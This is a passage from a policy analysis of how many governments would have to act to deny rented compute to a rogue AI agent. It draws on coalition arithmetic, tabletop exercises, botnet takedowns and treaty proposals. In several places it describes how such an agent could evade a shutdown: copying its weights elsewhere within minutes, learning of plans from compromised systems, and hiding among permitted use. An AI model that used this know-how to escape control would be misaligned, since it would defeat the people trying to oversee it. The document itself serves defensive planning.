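Now suppose that American companies run half of the capacity in each of the twenty-five smaller host countries in Case B. The US government can then order 72.5% of capacity shut down, the 60% in the United States plus 12.5% abroad. China brings the total to 87.5%. Each further host adds only 0.5 percentage points, because the US order already covers the other half of its capacity.

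| Target | Sum of shares | Governments needed | Without authority through operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.5 + 15 + (5 × 0.5) = 90 | 7 | 17 |
| 99% | 72.5 + 15 + (23 × 0.5) = 99 | 25 | 26 |

At the 90% threshold, the coalition needed 15 percentage points from the small hosts, and the United States now supplies 12.5 of them. At 99%, it needs almost all of the small hosts' capacity, including the half that only the host governments can order shut down. That half is still divided among twenty-five governments. The 1% that the coalition can leave running used to equal one small host's entire capacity and now equals the remaining halves of two, so the coalition needs only one fewer government.

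The true American share may be higher than half. Richardson and colleagues' data suggest that American companies run between 56% and 81% of AI capacity outside the United States and China. In Case B, the 90% coalition would then need five governments at 56% and two at 81%, while the 99% coalition would still need 25 and 22, respectively. The 99% coalition would fall to two governments only if American companies ran 96% of the capacity in every smaller country.

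An uneven distribution would help much more. Suppose American companies ran all the compute in twelve of the countries, half in one and none in the other twelve. The US government would have the same 12.5 points abroad, but the 99% coalition would need only 14 governments, because the United States could replace twelve hosts entirely. The number of governments needed for a strict target therefore depends much less on American companies' average share than on how many countries have at least some capacity that no American company runs.

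### The effective number of holders

Concentration has a more familiar measure, the effective number, which political scientists use to compare party systems. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

- Case A: 1 ÷ (0.75² + 0.15² + 20 × 0.005²) = 1 ÷ 0.5855, or about 1.7
- Case B: 1 ÷ (0.60² + 0.15² + 25 × 0.01²) = 1 ÷ 0.385, or about 2.6

Case A is thus about as concentrated as a world in which 1.7 governments had equal shares. The sum of squares is the chance that two randomly chosen units of capacity are under the same government, which is 59% in Case A and 39% in Case B.

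The effective number measures how concentrated capacity is, while the minimum coalition is the number of governments that must act. Going from Case A to Case B raises the effective number by less than one but adds fifteen governments to the 90% coalition. Small shares barely affect the effective number because its formula squares them. If the last 10% in Case A belonged to a hundred countries with 0.1% each, the effective number would still be 1.7, but the 99% coalition would grow from 20 governments to 92.

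Srinivasan and Lee criticised the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1, on similar grounds. In their example, 1,000 cryptocurrency exchanges are a more unequal group than ten miners, yet an attacker might have to compromise 57 of the exchanges but only three of the miners. The effective number is useful as a quick description of the compute market, but a government planning a shutdown needs to know how many governments would have to act.

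### Consent and delay

Each government has to agree and then act. Suppose, as in the earlier illustrations, that each independently agrees with probability 0.9. Suppose also that a government that agrees takes one day on average to act, with an exponentially distributed delay, so one that has agreed but not yet acted is as likely to act in the next hour as it was in the first hour.

With N governments, the first then acts after 1/N of a day on average, the next after another 1/(N − 1) of a day, and so on. The average wait for the last is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N days, which is 1.5 days for two governments.

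| Governments | Chance that all agree | Average wait for the slowest | If all agree, chance that all act within two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.5 days | 75% |
| 7 | 0.48 | 2.6 days | 36% |
| 17 | 0.17 | 3.4 days | 8% |
| 26 | 0.06 | 3.9 days | 2% |

The average wait grows slowly, since each extra government adds less than the one before, but the chance of meeting a deadline falls much faster. The chance that every government agrees and acts within two days is 61% with two governments and little more than 1% with seventeen.

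With seventeen governments, the first would act after about an hour and a half and the last after 3.4 days, so a rogue AI agent that noticed the first shutdowns would have more than three days to move its copies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) calls for international mechanisms to carry out shutdowns in several jurisdictions simultaneously. If governments agreed first and then acted at a set time, they would still have to wait for the slowest, but the agent would get less warning.

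A government may also divide the power to stop AI systems among several agencies, which *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues makes coordination harder. Its example is South Korea, where the head of any central administrative agency can ask another agency, the provider or the user for an emergency shutdown, so the law doesn't specify who acts. If three agencies all had to agree and each had an independent 90% chance of doing so, their government's chance of acting would be about 73%. The paper adds that whoever coordinates a stop across many sites must also verify that it has taken effect at every one. The table doesn't include the time this verification takes.

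### Testing the assumptions

The consent figures understate the chance of success for a coalition that asks more governments than it needs. In Case B, the 90% target requires the United States, China and any fifteen of the other twenty-five. If the coalition asks all twenty-five, at least fifteen will almost certainly agree, since each has a 90% chance of agreeing. The chance of success is therefore 81%, the same as for the United States and China alone. The average wait also falls from 3.4 days to about 1.6, because the coalition doesn't have to wait for the slowest small hosts.

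This works much less well at 99%, where the target allows few refusals. If a coalition asks every government, its chance of reaching 99% is:

- 55% in Case A, where two small hosts can refuse
- 22% in Case B, where only one can
- 44% in Case B with American operators, where two can

Authority through operators therefore doubles the odds at 99%, even though it reduces the minimum coalition only from 26 governments to 25. When that many governments might refuse, being able to tolerate one more refusal greatly improves the odds. So the size of the minimum coalition is a poor guide to the odds unless one also knows how many governments could replace a member that refuses.

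Governments also influence one another and respond to the same evidence. Suppose the evidence against the agent is strong half of the time and weak the other half, and each government agrees with a probability of 0.99 when it is strong and 0.81 when it is weak. Each government still agrees 90% of the time overall, but the chance that all seventeen agree rises from 17% to 44%. For two governments, the chance barely changes, from 81% to 82%. Influence can also make joint agreement less likely, for example if a government refuses because its rival is leading the effort. But even if the United States and China never refused on the same occasion, the chance that both would agree would be 80%. It is therefore reasonable to assume independence for two governments, but not for seventeen.

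Partial compliance still helps. If one small host in the seventeen-government coalition refuses, the others cover 89% of capacity instead of 90%. An American refusal would be far worse, because all the other governments together host only 25% of capacity in Case A and 40% in Case B. In this respect, the spread of accelerators makes compute denial a little more robust, because it depends less on any one government.

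Whether 89% is enough depends on the aim. If the coalition wants to limit the number of copies, each extra percentage point helps about as much as the last. If it wants to eliminate the agent entirely, the problem is more like eradicating a disease, where a campaign that prevents 99% of cases has still failed if the last 1% can spread again. Even full coverage of rentable capacity might not be enough, because r excludes personal computers and other machines outside data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that an agent spread widely over such machines would be much harder to shut down, and that finding the hardware a rogue AI runs on could be effectively impossible.

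Finally, the shares in Cases A and B are shares of all capacity, whereas the formula needs rentable capacity. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips but not who uses them, and points out that most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. The difference could be large. Suppose that only a third of American and Chinese capacity in Case A is for rent, but all of the capacity elsewhere is. The United States would then have 62.5% of rentable capacity, China 12.5% and each of the twenty others 1.25%. The 90% coalition would need 14 governments instead of 2, although no chip had moved:

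62.5 + 12.5 + (12 × 1.25) = 90

Case A's count of 20 governments could also be too high. If most machines in the smaller countries were public supercomputers that strangers can't rent, the 99% coalition would need fewer.

### When ranking gives the wrong answer

Ranking governments by their share of compute identifies the smallest coalition when each accelerator is under one government. If two governments have authority over the same accelerator, adding their shares counts it twice, and the governments with the largest shares may not form the smallest coalition.

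Suppose two countries, M and N, each host half of the world's capacity. Companies from a third country, C, run 60% of the machines in each, and local companies run the rest. C can then order off 60% of the world's capacity, and M and N can each order off 50%. Together, C and M can order off only 80%. Adding their shares double-counts the 30% of the world's capacity that C's companies run in M, which gives 110% and wrongly suggests that the two governments can stop everything.

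Even a ranking that avoids double counting gives too high a number here. It starts with C, which has the largest share, then adds the 20 points in M that C can't reach, then the 20 in N. This method needs three governments to pass 90%. But M and N can stop everything by themselves, so the minimum coalition is two.

Mathematicians call this a covering problem. Each government is a point, and each block of capacity is a line between its host government and its operator's home government. The task is to choose the fewest points that touch enough of the lines. *Parameterized algorithms for Partial vertex covers in bipartite graphs* (2019) studies a version in which the points form two separate groups and every line runs from one group to the other. Host and home governments don't form separate groups, because the United States is both, and because a line has the same government at both ends when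 a local company runs the machines.

An ordinary computer should have no trouble solving this covering problem exactly for thirty or forty governments, although exact solutions can be extremely slow to find when there are thousands of points. The hard part is getting the input, because nobody has published a table of rentable capacity by host and operator.

In Case B with American operators, ranking happens to give the right answer. The United States has to be in the coalition anyway because of the machines on its own soil, and so does China. After that, every remaining host adds the same 0.5 points. Ranking would become less reliable if companies from several other countries ran large sites abroad.

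The covering problem also assumes that either government can stop the machines alone. If the host and guest state of a data embassy must both consent to a shutdown, the coalition needs both governments before it can count that capacity. An American operator might also be unable to stop its machines if it has no remote access to them. A planner should enter such capacity under the governments that could have it stopped, even if others have a legal claim to it.

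## Acting together at short notice: exercises and precedents

No group of governments has had to cut off a rogue AI agent from compute, so the consent rates and delays in the calculations above are only assumptions. The nearest evidence comes from exercises in which officials act out a crisis, and from police operations against criminal computer networks. Police have taken down hundreds of servers in several countries at once, but they sometimes needed years of preparation, and the criminals often rebuilt their networks.

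### Exercises with officials

RAND, an American research organisation, has rehearsed the US response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this "Robot Insurgency" exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025. The players took the roles of the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

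In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. A week's delay is plausible. In July 2026, a week after an intrusion by AI agents ended, Hugging Face learned whose agents they were.

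The players' preferred response in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was behind it, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They didn't think the United States could do both. A coalition that guesses wrong in the first few days could therefore lose China's help, and no coalition can reach 99% of capacity without China.

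The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. In the second turn, all four groups wanted to strike back at the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

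Smith and colleagues mainly list what the players found they lacked, including a way to identify the attacker quickly and a response plan written in advance. They don't give a final plan for each group. The players doubted that the US government could shut down large numbers of systems at short notice, and they didn't know which ones to shut down first. They expected to need help from the companies that make and run the systems, some of which are foreign. Most of this discussion was about robots, vehicles and infrastructure. The players readily raised the idea of isolating a data centre, but the exercise didn't test whether officials could get access to rented accelerators cut off around the world.

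All four groups thought that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital but difficult to set up in the time available. They wanted plans for rapid diplomacy and a back channel to China that both sides had used before a crisis. Players in one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would also need a separate, secure way to talk. But every player had an American role, so the exercise offers no evidence about how often foreign governments would agree.

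Smith and colleagues report that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn. The scenario gave the agents at least a week to spread before anyone knew what they were. Compute denial would have a much better chance if it started earlier, when only a few operators were hosting copies of an agent.

European officials had similar problems. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model funded by the players' own government, for large numbers of cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they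 were in one. They also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

Acting against FlowGPT's developer would have meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a company the state had backed. This supports the concern that a government might protect a state-backed data centre. But the comparison is loose, because FlowGPT was the developer's main product, while a cloud company can drop one customer without losing much.

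If compute denial failed, governments would have no dependable fallback. Michael Vermeer, one of Smith's co-authors, wrote another RAND paper about last-resort measures against a rogue AI, such as shutting down the global internet. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found none of the three measures it examined reliable, and all could do catastrophic damage. That is a good reason to prepare for compute denial, though it isn't evidence that it would work.

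### Botnet takedowns

A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely, usually through command servers they rent or break into. To take one down, police have to find these servers, get legal authority in each country that hosts them, and act in all of those countries at about the same time. Compute denial would involve the same steps, so botnet takedowns are probably its best precedent.

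Emotet, which gave criminals a way into other people's computers, was one of the largest botnets of the 2010s. In January 2021, authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took control of it, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet* puts the number of its servers at several hundred. The operation took two years to plan, according to Packet Storm's *Emotet*. Emotet was back by November 2021, and within a few months it was again one of the world's most common kinds of malware.

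Operation Endgame, which began in May 2024, is a series of takedowns coordinated by Europol, the EU's police agency, and Eurojust, its agency for cooperation between prosecutors. *Operation Endgame Takes Down Droppers* (Riehle, 2024) reports that the first round led to four arrests and shut down several kinds of malware. Europol held more than 50 coordination calls to prepare for that round.

| Action | Countries | Servers taken down | What happened next |
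|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, January 2021 | 8 | Several hundred | Active again by November 2021 |
| Endgame, May 2024 | France, Germany, the Netherlands and many others | More than 100 | Police targeted Bumblebee and Trickbot again a year later |
| Endgame, May 2025 | 7 | More than 300 | Further rounds followed |
| Endgame, June 2026 | 6 | 326 | StealC had at least 102 servers in November |
| Endgame, November 2026 | 9 | 235 | Too early to tell |

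Microsoft nearly eliminated Trickbot in 2020, but its operators quickly restored it, according to TechTarget. Police shut it down in 2024, and it was on the target list again in May 2025, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants*.

StealC, a program that steals passwords, gives a better idea of how fast criminals rebuild. The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks* (2026) describes the June action against StealC and two other kinds of malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* (2026) reports that the action took down nearly 200 command servers belonging to StealC and a related program, Amadey. About five months later, police took down another 102 StealC servers, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware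 takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). Some of these may have survived the June action, but that action clearly hadn't eliminated StealC.

These coalitions were about as large as the smaller ones in the calculations above. Case B with American operators needed seven governments for the 90% target. A 99% target needed at least 20 in most of the calculations, far more than took part in the recent rounds of Endgame. The partners also had experience of working together. Cybernews' *Europol disrupts Gootloader, two other major malware operations* lists nine countries for November 2026, all in Europe or North America, as are the eight that acted against Emotet. A coalition for compute denial would probably need China and perhaps India or the Gulf states, so these operations are weak evidence of whether it would hold together.

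Sality, a botnet whose infected machines pass messages directly to one another rather than through a central server, took even longer to disrupt. At its peak it had up to a million machines. On August 31, 2026, authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania redirected its traffic so that the operator could no longer send commands, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Europol had supported work against Sality since 2017, and the partners held weekly calls before the action.

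Copies of a rogue AI agent could also coordinate without a central server. Redirecting their messages would isolate them from one another, but each copy could still decide what to do next. The coalition would therefore have to stop the copies themselves.

### Companies that host criminals

Some hosting companies don't want to help, such as "bulletproof" hosts, which rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints about them. The people running StealC had moved some of their servers to one of these, Virtualine/Omegatech, before that company was taken down in late October 2026, according to Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers*.

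McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, is an older and better-documented case. In 2008 its customers included the operators of several of the world's largest spam botnets, and the US government had not shut it down. That November, the Washington Post reporter Brian Krebs sent evidence of what McColo was hosting to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two companies that connected it to the rest of the internet. Both disconnected it, and worldwide spam fell by roughly two thirds almost overnight.

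A few days later, McColo briefly got back online through a third network company, TeliaSonera. Botnet operators used those hours to move control of their machines to servers in Russia. TeliaSonera then cut McColo off, but spam returned to about its old level within months.

Network suppliers could therefore help deny compute to a rogue AI if an operator and its governments refused to act. If the suppliers disconnected a data centre, an agent inside could keep running, but it could no longer attack anyone outside or copy itself to other operators. No government would have to give an order, and some of the suppliers might be in countries that wanted to help.

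But disconnecting an operator would cut off all its customers, so network suppliers would probably do it only if most of those customers were criminals or the operator had lost control of its machines. A large cloud company also connects through many suppliers, and in some countries the state controls the main ones. Even one remaining connection can allow a lot of damage, as happened during McColo's few hours with TeliaSonera.

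### How a rogue AI agent differs from a botnet

Police had months or years to prepare for most of these operations. They could collect evidence, apply for court orders and choose a day when everyone was ready, while the botnets kept operating. A coalition facing a rogue AI agent might have to do all of this while the agent was making more copies of itself.

The agent could also react much faster than the people behind StealC. Over a 10-gigabit connection, 100 gigabytes of model weights take 80 seconds to transfer. The agent would still need accelerators at the other end, but if it already had an account there, it could have a new copy running in minutes. People who run botnets rarely have access to police email, but an agent that is good at breaking into computers might learn of the preparations from an operator's or a ministry's systems. Arrests would help only if people were assisting the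 agent.

A rogue AI agent would be an easier target than a botnet in two respects. First, criminals can replace a botnet's command server cheaply in most countries because almost any ordinary computer will do, but a large AI model needs accelerators, which are expensive and available from far fewer companies. Second, a botnet's infected machines remain in homes and offices after police take the command servers, so whoever regains control has a network ready to use. An agent that lost its accelerators would have to start again with whatever copies of its weights it had stored.

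Investigators have also become faster. Microsoft used AI to analyse the malware in the June 2026 action and said this cut some tasks from hours or days to minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Similar tools might help an operator find suspicious accounts, but they wouldn't reduce the time it takes to get a minister's agreement in another country.

### Emergency channels in late 2026

Governments can't act together until they have told one another what is happening. Three international channels might help with this.

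| Channel | Members | Large hosts outside it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | United States and China | All others | Warn the other side |
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, Japan and France | China, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE weren't founders | Share testing methods and findings |
| Budapest Convention contact points | About 80 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan | China, India, Saudi Arabia, the UAE | Pass on warnings, request that another country preserve evidence |

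The United States and China announced their channel after President Trump and President Xi met in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two countries were still developing it on November 12, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

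Trump and Xi met again in China later that month. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But there was no public sign that the incident channel had opened.

The two countries host about 82% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 figures, so the channel connects the two governments a coalition would need most. It also resembles the back channel the RAND players wanted. But experts expect it to carry only notifications. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to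 do it.

Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. An agent that only rented servers under a false name might not meet either test, although early warning of it would be very useful.

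Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the September announcement, warns that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can follow it up. A process for denying compute would need, for example, a Chinese official who could answer the American warning and have Alibaba drop a customer the same day.

The network of AI institutes has more members but deals less with emergencies. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded it in November 2024, and it was renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members test AI models and compare methods. An institute that had tested a model might recognise its behaviour or know how many chips it needs, which would help other governments decide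 what to look for. However, the network can't order an operator to do anything. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers, institutes and government departments coordinate more closely across borders.

Of the three channels, only the one under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, was built for urgent requests. Each member must have a contact point that answers day and night. It can give technical advice, help to locate suspects and arrange for an operator to preserve records before they disappear. Records preserved at another country's request must be kept for at least 60 days so that the country has time to send a formal request for them. Once it does, they must be kept until the authorities decide on that request. Preserving records in this way could be very useful for tracing an agent from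 an internet address to a customer account.

A contact point can't order a shutdown in another country. It can only pass the request to its own authorities, who would need a domestic power like Australia's or Singapore's. Because the treaty deals with crime, a request is easier to justify when an agent has broken into something than when it is only renting machines.

A United Nations cybercrime convention, which China has signed, provides for similar contact points, but it takes effect only after 40 countries have ratified it. For now, Interpol, the international police organisation, covers some of the gaps. It has 196 member countries, including China, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and its command centre is open around the clock. It can pass on messages but can't give orders to national police forces.

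If German police traced an agent to Humain Cloud in Saudi Arabia, none of the three channels would connect them to the Saudi government. They could go through Interpol or the German embassy in Riyadh, but it would probably be quicker to phone Humain, send it the evidence and ask it to suspend the account.

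## Reducing the number in advance: fewer sites, hosting conditions and treaties

Governments can make compute denial easier before an emergency by keeping accelerators in fewer countries, requiring operators to prepare for a shutdown in return for chips or public money, or signing a treaty. All of these would require countries to give up some control over their machines, and many countries are building data centres mainly to gain that control.

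### Keeping accelerators in fewer places

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue for centralising compute. They examine how countries such as the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement, for example a limit on the size of training runs. If fewer countries have enough chips to break the agreement, fewer need to take part. Centralising compute within each country would also give inspectors fewer buildings to visit. They think the location of the chips matters more than who owns or uses them, because people can use chips remotely.

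This mostly applies to compute denial too, but inspectors have to enter a building, while an operator can suspend an account from anywhere. If fifteen small cloud companies moved their servers into one building but each kept running its own, a government would still have to contact all fifteen.

Scher and Thiergart suggest offering institutions cheap access to a large shared machine to get them to give up their own chips. Governments could also give tax breaks to universities and start-ups that put their chips in a big data centre. Within one country, these measures reduce the number of operators but not the number of governments. Sharing across borders can reduce both. The EU's AI Factory antennas already do this on a small scale.

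Suppose the twenty-five small hosts in Case B, each with 1% of capacity, moved all their accelerators to five of those countries, which would then have 5% each. The table assumes that the coalition asks every host and that each government has an independent 90% chance of agreeing.

| Small hosts | Target | Governments needed | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 with 1% each | 90% | 17 | 81% |
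| 5 with 5% each | 90% | 5 | 80% |
| 25 with 1% each | 99% | 26 | 22% |
| 5 with 5% each | 99% | 7 | 48% |

At the 90% target, the minimum coalition shrinks by twelve governments but the odds don't improve, because they still depend almost entirely on the United States and China. At 99%, the odds more than double. But a refusal would leave 5% of capacity running instead of 1%.

Countries that gave up their own sites would probably want guarantees. If each of the five hosts promised its guests not to stop their machines without permission, as under a strong data-embassy agreement, the coalition might need the consent of all twenty-five governments again. Large shared sites are also better targets for missiles, as the Gulf states have found, and for a rogue AI agent.

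A harsher way to centralise compute is to stop selling chips to most countries. Scher and Thiergart mention a policy under which the United States would by default refuse exports to countries that aren't close allies. They acknowledge that this could reduce American influence over AI in those countries and speed up China's chip production. They also acknowledge that centralising compute early may not be politically feasible. US policy has since moved towards promoting exports.

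### Duties in return for chips or public money

If accelerators are going to spread anyway, governments could at least require new hosts to prepare for a shutdown. A chip seller's government or a public funder could ask the operator for an emergency contact available day and night, a shutdown procedure that staff have practised, and checks on who its customers are. The contact would make the operator quicker to reach, practice would show whether staff can stop one account without stopping the whole hall, and the checks would help investigators trace the agent to a customer.

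These duties could make each government more likely to act in time, though they wouldn't reduce the number of governments needed. With seventeen governments, raising each one's chance of acting in time from 90% to 99% would raise the chance that all of them do from 17% to 84%. Cutting the coalition to eight governments, each still at 90%, would raise it only to 43%. Preparation is unlikely to get every government to 99%, because some will refuse for political reasons, but it could remove much of the delay caused by confusion.

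The cost is modest for a large operator. Covering a phone for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, although small companies could share a duty desk. Practising on one server with eight H100s would cost about $14 an hour in lost rent at the lowest Indian bid. Practising the closure of a full hall would cost far more, so operators would probably do it before customers moved in or during maintenance.

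*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes other duties for chip buyers, mainly to stop smuggling. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could get an exemption if they reported every resale or move. Officials would visit sites, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there. Together, these measures would give a coalition a much better list of operators than it has now.

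Another proposal is to use chips that stop working unless their permission is renewed at regular intervals. If chips renewed weekly, at times spread evenly over the week, half would stop within three and a half days of a decision to withhold permission. With daily renewal, half would stop within 12 hours. This could work even if the operator refused to help, but it would cut off every customer using those chips. It would also give whoever issued the permissions a remote off switch, which many of these countries are trying to avoid.

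The main weakness of conditions on sales is that they apply only to new chips. A supplier could ask existing customers to accept the conditions before their next order, but a host that has stopped buying would have little reason to agree. If the conditions became too burdensome, some buyers might turn to Chinese chips, as they might under strict rental controls.

### What the American export programme requires

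The US Commerce Department could attach such duties to its existing American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of companies that sell complete AI systems abroad, from chips to applications. The International Trade Administration (2026), which runs the programme, received 78 applications by the June 30 deadline. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that by November the department had picked 33 groups and renamed the programme American SI Exports, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence".

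According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, a proposal must include hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications. It must also name at least one target country or region, identify the foreign competition there and explain how the sale would serve US interests. A package is presumed to have enough American content if at least 51% of the hardware's value is American. Officials also consider export controls, end use and cybersecurity. Chosen groups may get introductions to foreign governments, faster licence reviews and referrals for federal financing.

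Neither Mondaq nor Edwards (2026), in *Commerce Dept Solicits Proposals for AI Exports Program*, lists an emergency contact, a practised shutdown procedure or checks on the people who later rent the machines as a requirement. The end-use and cybersecurity reviews would be an obvious place to add them, and officials may already ask for something similar in individual cases. Applicants must describe their business and operational model, so the department may learn who will run the machines abroad. Knowing this is more useful for compute denial than knowing the share of American hardware.

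Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the government should use the programme as a tool of economic statecraft, not just approve deals that companies would make anyway. The government could ask companies to accept shutdown duties in return for a faster licence. But companies that would make the deals anyway may not value this help much, and they could turn it down if the duties were expensive. A condition in the export licence itself would be harder to avoid.

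Agreements with allies also seem to focus on trade. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) describes a State Department programme, launched in August, to speed up trade in AI-related materials. The July rule for the UAE has no procedure for cutting off a customer. The EU's gigafactory tender makes customer checks a condition of public funding, so Europe can impose them without making its own chips.

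### A treaty covering every large cluster

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban large training runs and some research, with the aim of stopping anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, perhaps for decades. They didn't design it for an agent that has already escaped, but it would produce the list of accelerators that compute denial requires and that doesn't yet exist.

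The treaty would cover any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would count, while two would not. Each government would have 120 days to find the clusters on its territory and bring them into declared facilities that inspectors can visit.

Governments could look for the clusters by requiring owners to report them, checking chip sellers' records, interviewing people who build data centres, and sending police if they suspected someone was hiding chips. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared sites abroad. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and sites with 10,000 to be probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

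A large data centre could stay in place and in private hands as long as it was monitored. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. Each government would submit a register of its clusters, with locations and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. A government would normally need approval to move AI chips and would have to give 14 days' notice.

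The United States and China would start the coalition and form its Executive Council, which could make new decisions only if both agreed. Either could also veto the decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. The council could admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join the coalition, partly because of American and Chinese influence and partly in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China disputes its status, so Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections.

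Countries that stayed out of the treaty would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If they tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually take stronger action to disrupt the project. This might work over several years, but a holdout's existing chips would keep running, and its government might be less willing to help deny compute to a rogue AI if the coalition had spent years trying to isolate it.

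The treaty would also leave gaps. A cluster just below the limit could run two copies of a model that needs eight H100s, so a rogue AI agent could run 2,000 copies on a thousand such clusters. Inspectors at the declared facilities would mainly look for forbidden training. Since the treaty lets people keep running existing models, an agent based on one might look like permitted use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments would need more invasive controls if a model were dangerous just to run.

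They acknowledge the drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, losses for industry and investors, possible leaks of secrets through inspections, and the end of the American lead. They also say that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty. Compute denial doesn't require most of the treaty's provisions. A narrower treaty could keep the register and add emergency contacts and a shutdown procedure, without limiting training or research. Its drawbacks would be much smaller, but governments would still have to tell their rivals where their accelerators are.

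### Why a host might refuse

Governments have good reasons to be wary of this. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and a Brussels think tank, describes AI sovereignty as a country's ability to make its own decisions about important AI systems. It notes that American export controls have shown other countries how easily they could lose access to essential technology. Few governments would want an adversary's technology to run their power grid or emergency services.

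The Future Society reports that in June 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to cut off non-American access to its two most capable models, days after their release. It also reports that the US threatened tariffs when the European Commission enforced its digital laws against American companies. A government that depends on American compute might hesitate to enforce its own rules if it thought the US could respond by cutting off that compute.

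Domestic data centres could keep public services and defence systems running if a foreign supplier cut off access. Foreign AI companies may also want to use them, which would give the host country something to trade for guaranteed access to the best models. Supporters of a large European buildout hope it would make Europe a third power in AI, so that other countries wouldn't have to choose between the United States and China. They also argue that spreading compute across democracies avoids a single point of failure and allows more people to notice dangerous developments.

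The Future Society collects these arguments without endorsing them all, and it leaves open whether hosting compute would give Europe bargaining power. If foreign companies supplied most of the technology, a buildout might increase Europe's dependence. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country can control everything AI needs, from minerals to models. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which countries work out what they depend on and use several suppliers and partners. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund both think tanks and benefit from open markets. The conclusion still seems right, at least for chips, because so few companies can make advanced ones.

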